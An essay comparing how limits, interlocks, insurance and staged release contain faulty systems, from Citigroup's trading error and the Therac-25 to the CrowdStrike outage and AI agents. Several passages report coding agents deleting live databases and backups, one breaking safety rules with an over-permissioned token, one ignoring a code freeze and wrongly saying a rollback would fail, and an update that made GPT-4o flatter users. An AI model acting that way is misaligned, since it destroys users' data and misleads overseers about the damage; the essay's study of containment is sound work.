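Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a law firm's commentary, states that automated systems blocked 95% of the basket. The FCA (2024) reports in its summary of the case that controls blocked $255 billion, or 57%, a figure that covers only what never reached the trading algorithm. Adding the $163 billion of orders that other controls later suspended brings the total to $418 billion, or 94%, close to the law firm's figure. But almost all the suspended orders had already been partly filled.

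Even the 94% figure overstates how well the controls worked. Missing data and market holidays, rather than size limits, stopped $7 billion of the basket. The hard limit on each stock was $2 billion, so a basket of 349 stocks could have reached almost $700 billion without breaching it. The amount still on sale when the trader intervened was more than 400 times the intended basket. The London desk had no hard limit on the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. By 2022 that limit was $4 billion, and it would have rejected all $444 billion at once.

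Orders also reached the market slowly because the algorithm divided them into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's other main financial regulator, suggests that a limit on the rate of order messages caused most of the suspensions. A control that suspended a stock when its price moved too far caught only eight orders. Citigroup had widened that control's threshold from 5% to 15% during the turbulence of March 2020 and never reviewed it afterwards.

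Staff did little to limit the loss until the trader noticed an unexpected position and cancelled the basket. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and its replacements did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. They were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and did not realise that their own firm was selling. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and that team's email about the problem arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

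Citigroup lost $48 million, about 3.4% of what it sold. If the other $24.6 billion had been sold at the same percentage loss, it would have lost a further $840 million, and probably more, since larger sales push prices down further. Knight's staff had 45 minutes to act but failed to prevent a loss almost ten times as large as Citigroup's. Citigroup's trader took about 14 minutes to stop the selling, but the loss stayed smaller because the firm's algorithm sold slowly and other limits had already removed most of the orders.

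### Stopping a loss and paying for it

Capital determines whether a firm can pay for a faulty program's losses, but it does not slow the program's trading. Knight could barely pay for the losses from its router's orders. Knight Capital Group (2012) told its shareholders that the loss had significantly depleted its capital, and that customers and trading partners had lost confidence in the firm. It raised $400 million within days, in exchange for shares convertible into about 73% of the company. A firm can therefore fail while it still has capital, if others stop lending to it or trading with it.

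Knight's capital contained the damage in one sense, because most of the loss fell on Knight and its owners. The firm said that none of its customers had been hurt, Popper reported. But in 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading, so some other investors got worse prices and others got better ones. Much of Knight's loss became other people's profit, which is common in trading but rare in other accidents.

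When the harm falls on outsiders, capital limits only what the firm can pay. Suppose a company with $10 million in capital sells software that gives patients wrong doses and causes $50 million of harm. The company pays $10 million and closes, and the patients bear the other $40 million. Its owners would also have little financial reason to add a safeguard that reduced the harm to $20 million, since they would lose $10 million either way. A limit on doses would protect patients regardless of how much capital the company had.

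Fines can make a firm bear some of the cost it imposes on others. Two regulators fined Citigroup a combined £61.6 million, more than its trading loss. But a fine also has to come out of the firm's capital, and it does not usually go to the people who were harmed.

### Limits on what an agent may do

An AI agent acts through other systems, so those systems can limit it just as a broker limits a trading program. A spending ceiling caps the money the agent can commit, including the fees for its own model use. A rate limit caps the number of actions it can take in a given time. Permissions determine which actions it can take and on which records.

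A hypothetical refund agent is allowed to issue up to 30 refunds an hour of up to $200 each, with a ceiling of $2,000 a day. If a fault makes it issue the largest refund every time, it pays out at a rate of $6,000 an hour and reaches the daily ceiling after 20 minutes. But if the company runs 50 such agents with separate ceilings, a fault in the model they share could cost $100,000 in a day. The company therefore also needs a ceiling on the total, as Citigroup needed one on the whole basket.

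The trading cases suggest other requirements. A ceiling has to include payments that the agent has ordered but the bank has not yet made. Otherwise the agent can exceed it, as Knight's trading groups could. The system that makes the payment has to enforce the ceiling, because the model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. This check is more useful if it does not depend on the agent's software. Hardware interlocks meet that condition more fully.

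The agent must also be unable to raise its own limit. Traders at Citigroup changed the maximum order size in one system 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. Under the US market access rule, only the broker providing access may adjust the financial limits during the day. An agent allowed to edit its own settings would have more freedom than the rule gives a broker's customers.

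In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live databases and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. The most recent surviving copy was three months old. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion article that relies on the founder's public account, attributes the damage to an API token (a digital key that determines what its holder may do on a service) with too many permissions. The agent broke safety rules by using the token, but the token still worked.

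A spending ceiling would not have helped PocketOS, because deleting data costs almost nothing. A limit of, say, ten actions a minute would not have helped much either if a few commands could do all the damage. Nobody could have been expected to intervene within nine seconds. A token without permission to delete live data would have stopped the agent, and backups that the same token could not reach would have made the deletion reversible.

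PocketOS is only one case, and the account of it comes from the company's side. Well-documented examples of a limit that stopped a faulty agent are harder to find. Little can be inferred from this about how often such limits work, because an agent that stops at its limit rarely makes the news. The message limit at Citigroup is better evidence that a cap on the number of actions can contain an error, although that case involved an ordinary trading algorithm and a person's typing mistake.

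Regulators have so far asked for little that is specific to AI agents. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warns in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that agents may act beyond what their user intended or authorised. It suggests that firms consider how to restrict agents' actions, track their decisions and decide where a person should approve them. FINRA also says its existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology, so an AI agent that trades through a US broker is already subject to the broker's order limits.

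### Harm that nobody can count in advance

A refund request contains an amount, so a payment system can check that amount against a ceiling before any money moves. The same is true of purchases, bank transfers and calls to paid services. Wrong medical advice contains no amount to check. One sentence telling a patient to stop a necessary drug may be more dangerous than a thousand wrong answers about opening hours, even though each is only a few words long. A limit on the number of answers would reduce the total harm, but it would block good advice at the same rate as bad.

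Numerical limits can apply to some parts of medicine. Pharmacy software can reject any dose above a fixed maximum, whether a person or a program proposed it, but it would still accept a normal dose of the wrong drug.

A company can also limit how many lines of code an agent changes, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its danger. Knight's $460 million loss depended on one counting step that somebody had moved seven years earlier. Limiting what the finished code may do is more useful. Knight could not have known in advance that Power Peg was faulty, but it could have stopped the router from sending millions of orders to fill 212 customer orders.

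False statements can also cause losses far beyond what it costs to produce them. *The coverage gap*, published in the newsletter aicentral, describes a lawsuit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company. The company alleges that an AI summary in Google's search results falsely stated that the state attorney general had sued it, and that this cost it $25 million in sales in 2024. It is seeking more than $110 million. A cap on spending or on the number of searches would not have distinguished a false summary from a true one.

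### How insurers have responded

Insurance adds another firm's capital to that of the company at fault, so it can pay victims whom the company could not afford to compensate, but only after the damage. Until recently, many policies covered AI losses without mentioning them. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* calls this "silent AI" coverage. An ordinary cyber policy, for example, might have paid for a data leak through a chatbot. Insurers wrote this cover for mistakes that happened one at a time, but an AI system can repeat the same mistake for every customer before anyone notices.

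In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that large insurers were asking US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. According to aicentral, they included AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, whose proposed wording would exclude claims linked to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion immediately. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard wording for much of the US market introduced generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims such as injury and property damage. One version excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims, and another leaves physical harm covered.

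These exclusions are optional. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026), a law firm's guide for policyholders, argues that many AI losses still fall under traditional policies, though the next renewal may change that. Leading cyber insurers now explicitly cover some AI losses instead of excluding them. Infosecurity Magazine warns that this cover often has its own low limit, so a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. The cover may also require an intrusion, in which case it might pay nothing for an incident like the one at PocketOS, where the agent used a valid token.

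Newer policies address such cases directly. The insurer Cowbell plans to offer one to small and medium-sized US businesses from 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy is designed for agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, and it could cover losses including misdirected transactions and runaway usage charges. A working spending ceiling would also limit those two kinds of loss, so an insurer has a reason to ask whether a customer has one.

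Large AI developers cannot buy as much insurance as they want. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, while the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover. George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells AI insurance, said cover on that scale does not exist. Existing policies often depend on simulated tests of how frequently a model makes mistakes, so buying one brings some outside scrutiny even when the payout would be small.

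Insurers worry most about one fault that reaches many customers. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at a single company, but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error. If each of those claims reached the $500,000 ceiling in the earlier example, the total would be $5 billion. Some insurers therefore exclude any event in which a single AI failure harms many customers. This exclusion is a position limit that the insurer sets for itself, and the excluded losses stay with the companies that used the model and the people they harmed. Some in the industry want a US government backstop, which would pass part of those losses to taxpayers.

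## What did hardware interlocks do that software checks did not?

Order limits like Citigroup's are programs that check other programs. A hardware interlock uses a sensor and an electrical circuit instead, so it can still work when the machine's software is wrong. The Therac-25 is the best-known example of a machine without one. It gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. There was no official investigation, so information about how the manufacturer developed its software is incomplete (Leveson, *Medical Devices*).

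### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread across the treatment area to a safe strength. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target that gave off X-rays, and a "flattener" made the X-ray beam uniform. The flattener absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times as strong as electron mode did.

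The magnets, target and flattener sat on a turntable, and the computer moved the right equipment into the beam's path. A third position, used without the beam, held a mirror and a light for aiming. The main danger was that the machine might fire its X-ray current with no target or flattener in place.

Manufacturers traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to prevent this, according to *Turntable Positioning*, a sidebar to the 1993 article. The Therac-25 replaced many of them with software checks. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had built the earlier Therac-20 with a French company by adding a computer to a machine that hospitals had already used without one. The Therac-20 kept that machine's interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and chose not to duplicate all the hardware protection. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming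 errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number.

### Eight seconds at the keyboard

On 21 March 1986, a patient at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, was due to receive 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) in electron mode. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by habit, noticed the mistake, and moved the cursor up to change it to "e" for electron. The screen showed "verified" and "beam ready", and she turned on the beam.

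One part of the program used the mode she had typed to position the turntable. Another used it to choose the beam settings, then took about eight seconds to set a group of bending magnets. It should have checked for corrections throughout that time, but it did so only while a flag was on, and it switched the flag off after the first magnet. If the operator finished her correction within the eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. Apparently no part of the program compared the turntable's position with the beam settings.

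Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose. The machine stopped itself only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. The console then showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose of 6 units instead of 202. The reading was far too low because the radiation had overwhelmed the ion chambers, the sensors that measured it.

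The operator was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed "P" to proceed and the beam fired again. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she did not know the patient was trying to get up from the table. He died of complications five months later. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died three weeks later.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day after the first accident but did not reproduce the fault. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until he could reproduce it at will, which took practice because he had to type fast enough to trigger the fault.

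### A check that the program skipped

The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987, had a different cause. This time the program included a check on the turntable's position, which it ran whenever a certain number in memory was not zero. To keep the number above zero, the program added one to it on every pass through the setup routine. But the number was stored in a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check.

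The operator moved the turntable to the mirror position to aim the beam, then gave the "set" command just as the number reached zero. The beam came on at full energy with no target in place. After two attempts, the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He already had terminal cancer, and he died in April of complications related to the overdose.

Testing could easily have missed this fault. If each press of the button had a one-in-256 chance of coinciding with a skipped check, a tester who pressed it 100 times would have had only about a one-in-three chance of finding the problem.

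The Therac-25 also had three small switches that sensed the turntable's position. They did not help at Yakima, because their signal went to the computer, and the program did not check it at the critical moment. So an interlock needs its own connection to the off switch as well as its own measurement.

### The same fault in the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same fault, since it shared some software with the Therac-25. He had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started training on the machine, sometimes three times a week, and then not again for months. New students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain sequences of corrections blew the fuses, and he traced the problem to the programming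 error behind the Tyler accidents. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored how the electron beam was spreading and kept it from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance.

The Therac-25 and Therac-20 provide something close to a controlled comparison. The same error, triggered by the same kind of keystrokes, killed two people on the Therac-25 and blew fuses on the Therac-20. The machines differed in other ways, including how they accelerated electrons, but those differences are unlikely to explain the result, because the Therac-20's protective circuits are known to have blocked the beam. The comparison covers only the Tyler fault, so it does not show that the Therac-20's hardware would have stopped every other error, or how often such circuits fail.

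An interlock can also hide the error whose effects it blocks. Fuses had been blowing in Chicago ever since the centre acquired its machine, but nobody had connected this with the software. If someone had investigated earlier, AECL might have found the fault before the accidents in Texas. People therefore need to treat each trip of an interlock as a warning.

### The correction of 1987

In July 1985, long before the last accident, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. A consultant to the clinic then recommended that AECL add a device to measure the turntable's position independently of the computer, and Canada's radiation regulator requested one too. AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure, and changed the switches and software instead. It claimed that these changes had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of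 magnitude", or 100,000 times. When a patient in Yakima developed burns that December, hospital staff cited this claim as a reason to rule out an overdose.

Some hospitals added their own protection. A clinic in Vancouver installed an interlock that checked the current of the Therac-25's electron gun. AECL called the interlock redundant, but other users of the machine disagreed.

After the second accident at Yakima, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for routine use of the machine to stop. An FDA official wrote in February 1987 that his centre could not find every way the software could fail. AECL corrected the known programming errors and also added hardware, including a circuit that could shut off the beam after one unsafe pulse.

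The machine delivered radiation in short pulses. The new circuit compared the ion chambers' signal for each pulse with a fixed threshold. If a pulse was too strong, the circuit blocked the trigger for the next one. It did not depend on the mode the operator had selected or on the program's calculations. Only administrative staff could reset the circuit, so the operator could not restart the beam by pressing "P". One excessive pulse could still reach the patient, so a separate interlock kept the beam from starting if the turntable was in the wrong position.

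The circuit measured the radiation directly, whereas the program had relied on its own record of how it had set up the machine. But direct measurement can also fail, as it did at Tyler, where the ion chambers gave a falsely low dose reading because they could not measure such intense radiation. An overwhelmed sensor can still show that a pulse is above a limit, provided the limit is well within the range it can measure. FDA reviewers also suggested warning operators when the chambers were overwhelmed.

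Ed Miller, the FDA official in charge of enforcing these standards, wrote later that year that he would not be surprised if more software errors appeared. But he was confident that the added hardware and software features would prevent further catastrophes, Leveson and Turner report. His agency had approved the changes, but his forecast did not depend on finding every error first.

### Interlocks that moved into software

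Thirty years later, *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) reviewed what engineers had learned. Leveson writes that software still often replaces hardware interlocks in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons, and that software often controls the hardware that remains. Hardware controlled by software can look safer than it is. A valve that closes only on a program's command will stay open if the program fails to send it, however reliable the valve. Leveson bases her claims about current practice on decades of investigating accidents and reading reports about them, and gives no count of how many machines have lost their interlocks.

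Replacing hardware interlocks with software checks can save companies money, because hardware adds a cost to every unit while software costs almost nothing to copy. Software can also set a different limit for each patient, whereas a fixed circuit has to allow the largest dose any patient might need. Leveson wants protection in both the program and the system around it.

She also argues that almost all software accidents come from flawed requirements, where the program does what its designers specified but they specified the wrong thing. A software check based on the same specification is likely to repeat the mistake. A hardware dose limit can stop an overdose whether it came from a coding error, a bad requirement or a typing mistake, although somebody still has to choose the right limit.

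### When an AI model controls a machine

Independent physical limits should also work well for machines that an AI model controls, because an interlock does not require a list of all the ways the software might fail. The FDA could not make such a list for the Therac-25's program, which ran on a computer with 32 kilobytes of memory, and nobody could make one for a large AI model either. The examples below are hypothetical.

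| What the model controls | Independent limit | What the limit could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A drug pump | A flow sensor that closes a valve | A normal dose of the wrong drug |
| A robot arm | A force sensor that cuts power to the motors | A gentle movement that knocks over a flask of acid |
| A vehicle | A governor that caps its speed | A slow collision with a pedestrian |
| A chemical plant | A relief valve that opens at a set pressure | Spoiled products at normal pressure |

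Suppose most patients need 2 millilitres of a painkiller an hour and a few need 8. A flow sensor that closes the pump's valve at 10 would block a model's mistaken order of 200, but not an order of 9 for a patient who needs 2. A nurse could set a lower limit for that patient, but she would have to enter it directly on the pump, where the model could not change it.

The limit also needs a safe way to stop the machine. A radiotherapy machine can shut off its beam at any moment, and the patient can finish the treatment another day. Cutting power to a car on a motorway may cause the crash that the interlock was meant to prevent, and a robot arm without power may drop what it is holding. For slow movements, AECL's correction included a foot switch that the operator had to hold down while certain parts of the machine moved. This only works if somebody is standing next to the machine and the right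 response to any doubt is to stop it moving.

### When an AI agent deletes a database

An agent that edits records moves nothing a sensor could measure. The nearest substitute for an interlock is a permission check in the database or cloud service, which blocks certain commands regardless of the agent's reasoning. Another substitute is a backup the agent cannot reach. Both rely on software, so they are less independent than a circuit, but they can be much simpler than the model and outside its control.

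In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live company database while helping the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin build software that used it. Lemkin had declared a "code freeze", meaning that nothing should be changed. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then reported that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. The Therac-25's console had similarly misled its operator by showing a low dose after an overdose. In both cases, the faulty system gave unreliable information about the damage it had done.

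Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating the development database from the live one "to prevent this categorically", as Tom's Hardware quotes him. If the agent cannot reach the live database, this is a stronger protection than a code freeze, because it does not depend on the agent following an instruction. However, Masad was describing his own company's product, and his statement does not show that the separation works.

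In April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live data along with its backups, which were not independent because they were on the same storage volume. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting the volume, and guessed wrongly about what the command would affect. PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, carried out the command without asking for confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. A backup on the same volume protects against a damaged file but not against the loss of the volume, a common-mode failure that destroys both copies.

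An agent also deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. The cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, restored the data within 24 hours. The owner, Alexey Grigorev, then added backups in more places, daily restore tests, and deletion protection in his cloud settings. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* notes that none of these measures changed the agent itself.

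Newer models have not eliminated such mistakes. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 deleted a live database that it had mistaken for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). A few incidents cannot show whether the rate is rising or falling. But confusion between test and live systems also contributed to the Replit and PocketOS incidents, so it is a good target for a fixed check. Like an interlock on the turntable, the check would establish the system's actual state instead of relying on the agent's assumption.

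Deletion is unusually easy to block because a database can detect the command, but it cannot detect that an address is false. Backups can reverse wrong edits only if somebody notices in time. A company that keeps backups for 30 days cannot use them to correct an error it discovers after 60.

### Why advice has no dose

An ion chamber can protect a patient because the harm depends largely on the strength of the radiation, and engineers can set a limit before treatment starts. Written advice has no such quantity for a sensor to measure or a spending ceiling to limit. For example, "Take two tablets" may be right for one patient and fatal for another, and no device can determine which from the words alone.

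A company could have a second AI model check the first one's answers, but this would be a second opinion, not a measurement. Suppose the first model gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 100, and the checker misses one dangerous answer in ten. If their errors are independent, one dangerous answer in 1,000 gets through. But if half of the dangerous answers come from mistakes that both models learned, the checker will approve all of that half and a tenth of the rest, raising the rate to 5.5 in 1,000. Models trained on similar data could well share mistakes.

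Sometimes a model's advice leads to a physical action that a device can limit. If a doctor follows the advice and programs a pump to give ten times the right dose, the pump's flow sensor can still close the valve. Refusing a loan or rejecting a job applicant involves no physical action for such a device to limit.

An interlock that limits excess also cannot detect when there is too little of something. Leveson and Turner report that at a meeting in 1986, hospitals that used the Therac-25 discussed other problems that gave patients 10 to 30% too little radiation. A circuit that reacts to a pulse above a threshold would not have detected these underdoses, which may let a tumour survive. Similarly, no interlock will trip if an AI model overlooks a tumour on a scan, and the patient may go untreated.

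## How much protection came from small numbers of machines?

The Therac-25 had fewer hardware interlocks than the Therac-20, and nobody found a programming error in it until ten months after its first known overdose. Yet Leveson and Turner count only six known overdoses. One reason is that few hospitals had the machine. According to btw.media, which takes the figure from Leveson and Turner's investigation, there were eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada.

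### From eleven machines to a thousand

The first and last overdoses were about nineteen months apart. Eleven machines running for that long make 209 machine-months, which works out to an average of about one overdose per machine every three years. At that rate, 1,000 machines would have given about 29 overdoses a month, or 545 in nineteen months.

This estimate is rough, partly because it is based on only six accidents. If accidents happen at random, a count of six is compatible with a true average of about two to thirteen, so the estimate for 1,000 machines could be from 200 to 1,200. The accidents were also not fully random, since the two at Tyler involved the same operator.

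The estimate also assumes that 1,000 machines would have stayed in use for the full nineteen months. At 29 overdoses a month, the sixth would have come within a week. If doctors and regulators had needed to see six cases before they acted, the total would have been about six however many machines there were. The total would have reached 545 if they had still needed nineteen months to act.

The manufacturer's behaviour suggests that more cases would have brought earlier action. According to btw.media, the manufacturer, AECL, told the hospital in Yakima in February 1986 that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused its patient's burns, and cited the absence of similar incidents. With 1,000 machines, there would have been a similar incident almost every day. But some delay would have remained however many machines there were, because radiation burns can take weeks to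 develop and a hospital then has to rule out other causes. If the problem had taken two months to recognise with 1,000 machines in use, about 57 patients would have received overdoses, nearly ten times the actual number.

Having few machines kept the number of overdoses per month low but also helped the faults go unrecognised. According to Leveson and Turner, Ed Miller of the FDA noted that the machines had run for thousands of hours in factories and hospitals without an accident.

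### One file and 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its security program, Falcon. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, an average of about 109,000 for every minute it was available.

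The computers that crashed made up less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them did important work. CrowdStrike's customers included 298 of the 500 largest US companies by revenue, according to written evidence to Congress from one of its executives, *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024). The crashes disrupted airlines and hospitals, where staff had to work by hand. Counting machines without considering what they do can therefore be a poor way to measure exposure.

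Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer instead of a single program. CrowdStrike releases new versions of Falcon and, between versions, sends out small configuration files with rules that describe signs of an attack.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a version of the program released in February 2024. That version introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. This did no harm as long as a rule accepted any value in the 21st field, because the program then didn't need to read that field. Every rule in CrowdStrike's automated tests accepted any value there, as did the four rules the company sent to customers in March and April.

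On 19 July a new rule required a particular value in the 21st field. The program tried to read a value that did not exist, so it read memory past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had a separate program, the Content Validator, to check each file before release. It approved this file because it was built on the same false assumption as the rule, that Falcon would supply 21 values.

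### Why the file skipped staged release

CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon in stages, first to its own staff, then to customers who had volunteered to be early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to the configuration files, so a customer running an older version of the program still received each new file immediately.

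Meyers told a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives that CrowdStrike sent 10 to 12 of these files a day to all customers "in one session". The company had not treated them as code because they contained only information about threats. It also wanted them to arrive quickly, since a customer without the latest rules might miss a new kind of attack.

Staged release would have been very effective against this fault because it crashed computers soon after they received the file. A first stage of 1,000 machines would almost certainly have revealed it. Even if CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the machines and taken the same 78 minutes to react, the fault would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

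At the House hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell recalled that a faulty update from another security company, Symantec, had crashed Windows computers in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates gradually, moved code out of the kernel and built a way for crashed computers to recover automatically.

### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did little for those already down, because the file was on their disks. Falcon's kernel component loads while Windows is still starting, so a computer could crash again each time it restarted. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes more than 8 million systems going into reboot loops. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that code in the kernel cannot fail and restart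 like an ordinary application.

Somebody therefore had to repair each computer by hand unless the organisation's administrators could automate the work, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. If each repair had taken fifteen minutes, repairing all 8.5 million computers would have taken more than 2 million hours, or about a year's work for 1,000 people. All the affected organisations also needed technicians on the same day. One congressman said that workers in rural Mississippi might have waited days for the right person to arrive, and Meyers said he had offered to drive ten hours to help a customer.

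Repairs sped up on 22 July, when CrowdStrike introduced automated methods. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the usual number of Windows sensors (copies of Falcon) were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete by 29 July. The "hours until stopped" in the damage formula were 78 minutes if they count only the release of the file, but up to ten days if they count the time the disabled computers took to recover.

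### What changed afterwards

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch, changed Falcon so that it no longer reads beyond the end of the list, and began to test every field with a specific value. These measures prevent a repeat of the same fault. To limit the damage from faults that nobody has thought of, the company now releases configuration files in stages to successively larger groups of computers, called "rings". At each stage it waits, collects data on crashes, false alarms and slow performance, and withdraws the file if something looks wrong.

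Customers can choose to receive the files early, at the normal time or after a further delay, or to refuse them. A hospital could put a few test computers in the early group and update the rest later. Meyers said CrowdStrike could not override these choices in an emergency. Customers can therefore delay a file even if the company wants it installed immediately, but those who do will get protection against new attacks later.

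*Microsoft to make Windows more resilient following 2024 IT outage* (Jones, 2025) also describes a planned feature for restoring crashed machines quickly. Microsoft has built an optional way for security programs to work outside the kernel (CRN, *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*) and encourages the makers of those programs to release updates more safely. Most of the evidence that these changes work comes from the companies that made them, and a fault serious enough to test them may not occur for years.

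### The arithmetic of deliberate smallness

The Therac-25's small numbers were an accident of the market. Staged release creates the same protection on purpose, by keeping exposure low until an update has had time to fail. How well it works depends mainly on how often the fault shows itself. If a fault occurs independently in a share *p* of uses, the chance of at least one case in *n* uses is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

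Suppose a developer tries an update in 30,000 uses. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses has a 95% chance of appearing at least once, but a fault that occurs once in a million uses has only a 3% chance. Full release may involve far more uses than any trial. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, so even one use each would produce that many uses in a week. The table shows what would happen with faults of different frequencies, including in a first stage limited to 1% of those users.

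| Fault occurs once in | Chance of appearing in 30,000 trial uses | Average cases in a first stage of 12 million uses | Average cases in 1.2 billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 uses | 95% | 1,200 | 120,000 |
| 100,000 uses | 26% | 120 | 12,000 |
| 1,000,000 uses | 3% | 12 | 1,200 |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once takes three times as many uses as the average number between cases, or 3 million uses for a fault that occurs once in a million. Few developers could have people check that many answers before release, but a small first stage easily produces them. Most of the testing then happens on real users, and some of them are harmed. Stopping after the first stage in the table would leave 12 people with a bad answer instead of 1,200.

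This works only if somebody recognises the harm. Suppose only one in 100 people who receive a bad answer notices and reports it. The first stage would still produce 12 cases on average, but the chance of even one report would be only 11%. After the overdose at Yakima in December 1985, the patient had burns in a pattern of parallel stripes, but Leveson and Turner note that nobody acknowledged a malfunction until people understood the later accidents.

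A staged release can reveal a problem only if the first group uses the system as everyone else will, and for long enough for the problem to appear. Early adopters may be unusually skilled, or may use a chatbot for programming while most people ask it about their health. Knight Capital installed its new code gradually, but this revealed nothing because nobody was using the code yet. If an AI model gives bad advice about pensions, the harm might not appear for decades, far longer than any developer would wait between stages.

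### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot update can reach even more people than CrowdStrike's file did. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

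OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have supported their impression. It released the update because of the positive results.

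The trial had enough users but measured the wrong thing. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. People often like flattery, so a model could score well because it flattered them. A larger trial would have measured the same preference more precisely. OpenAI initially thought training had a similar weakness, because the update added people's ratings as a reward, which may have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

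The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The last stage of the release took about a day, but the fault took two or three days to become clear.

OpenAI later added tests for sycophancy and said that poor behaviour could block a release even when the metrics were good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some updates and comment on them directly. Volunteers who explain what they dislike could catch a fault that ratings miss, unless the model's flattery sways them too.

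### How developers stage releases in 2026

The largest AI developers now often release new models to a limited group first. OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access to GPT-6 Astra from 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days" (*GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

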